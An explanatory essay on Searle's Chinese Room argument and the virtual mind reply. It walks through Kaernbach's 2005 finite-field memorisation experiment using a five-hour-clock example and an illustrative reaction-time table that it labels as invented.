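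According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaernbach tested the virtual mind theory empirically in 2005, with negative results. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a limited set of elements that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) according to the usual laws of arithmetic, but with letters in place of the numbers. They first looked up the answers in a table, as the man in the room does, and eventually memorised it, as in the internalised version. A control group did the same task but knew what the letters stood for.

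A small invented example shows what this is like. Imagine a clock with only five hours, numbered 0 to 4. Three hours after 4 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so on this clock 4 + 3 = 2. Now let K stand for 0, R for 1, B for 2, T for 3 and M for 4. Addition then looks like this:

| | B | K | M | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | M | B | R | T | K |
| **K** | B | K | M | R | T |
| **M** | R | M | T | K | B |
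| **R** | T | R | K | B | M |
| **T** | K | T | B | M | R |

Someone who sees "M, T" finds row M and column T and answers "B". After enough practice she can answer without the table. She will always add correctly on a five-hour clock, but she may not know that she is adding.

In Kaernbach's experiment, the participants who hadn't been told about the numbers mastered the rules but didn't report any understanding of what the rules were about. This agrees with what Searle said about the man in the room. But these participants might have had knowledge of the numbers that they couldn't report, so Kaernbach also looked at how long they took to answer.

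People who know they are adding take longer over some sums than others. If the uninformed participants hesitated over the same problems, something in them might have been adding too. Kaernbach found that the two groups' reaction times correlated quite strongly, but closer analysis showed that he could explain this by memory load and response priming, neither of which has anything to do with numbers. Memory load is how much a participant had to keep in mind to find the answer. Response priming makes people quicker to give an answer that something they have just seen has prepared. He found no trace of hidden knowledge beyond these effects.

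The table of letters shows how such a resemblance can come about. A participant may soon notice that K never changes the other letter, which covers 9 of the 25 squares, and that the order of the letters doesn't matter, which leaves only ten more pairs to memorise. Problems with K are therefore easy to remember, and their answer is always one of the letters in the question. People who memorised the table and people who know that K is zero would both answer these problems quickly, but for different reasons.

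Suppose the average times were as follows. The figures are invented.

| Letters | In numbers | Answer | Informed group (seconds) | Uninformed group (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, R | 0 + 1 | R | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| K, M | 0 + 4 | M | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R, R | 1 + 1 | B | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| R, T | 1 + 3 | M | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| B, T | 2 + 3 | K | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| M, T | 4 + 3 | B | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Across all six problems, the correlation between the groups is about 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the two problems that contain K, it is exactly 0. Only the informed group slows down as the sums get larger. The resemblance comes entirely from K, and a participant can learn how K behaves without knowing that it is zero.

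Even a participant skilled at codes couldn't work out the numbers from this table. K has to be zero, but R could be 1, 2, 3 or 4. If R is 2, for example, then B is 4, T is 1 and M is 3, and every entry is still correct. A second table, for multiplication, would show which numbers the letters stand for, because 1 is the only number besides zero that gives itself when multiplied by itself. A finite field includes both tables, so Kaernbach's participants had rules with a definite arithmetical meaning that they could in principle have discovered.

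His result is evidence against the idea that practice with symbols gradually gives people an unconscious grasp of what the symbols mean. The uninformed participants had a fair chance to show such a grasp and showed none, at least on this task. If they had slowed down on larger sums, we would naturally have concluded that they had picked up something about numbers without being able to say so.

But that would have been unconscious understanding on the part of the participants. Kaernbach was targeting the virtual mind reply, and it is hard to see how a participant's reaction times could reveal somebody else's understanding. If the operator's steps produce the second mind, its thinking takes exactly as long as those steps. There is no separate process that could make the operator faster or slower, so memory load and priming would fully explain his reaction times whether or not a second mind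 existed. The experiment could detect a second mind only if it affected the operator in some further way, as Penrose expected it would.

The task was also much too small. Hardly any computationalist thinks that a mind arises from the arithmetic of a finite field, and Sloman and Croucher would point out that the letters have no connection with beliefs, motives or perceptions. Even a small language model has 7 billion parameters, 280 million times the number of squares in the table above. Computationalists and Searle would both have predicted that Kaernbach would find no second mind, so the result doesn't favour either view.

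Some computationalists would find it harder than others to reply that the task is too small. McCarthy said that a thermostat has beliefs, and by that standard a memorised table might well know how to add on a five-hour clock. He could still accept Kaernbach's result, since for him such knowledge would amount to reliably giving the right answers, which the participants did. But this sort of knowledge doesn't require a subject and would not count as a second mind.

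A proper test would need a person to run a program that computationalists regard as sufficient for a mind, which would take far longer than a human lifetime. Any second mind could also express itself only through the Chinese answers, which Searle would not accept as evidence.
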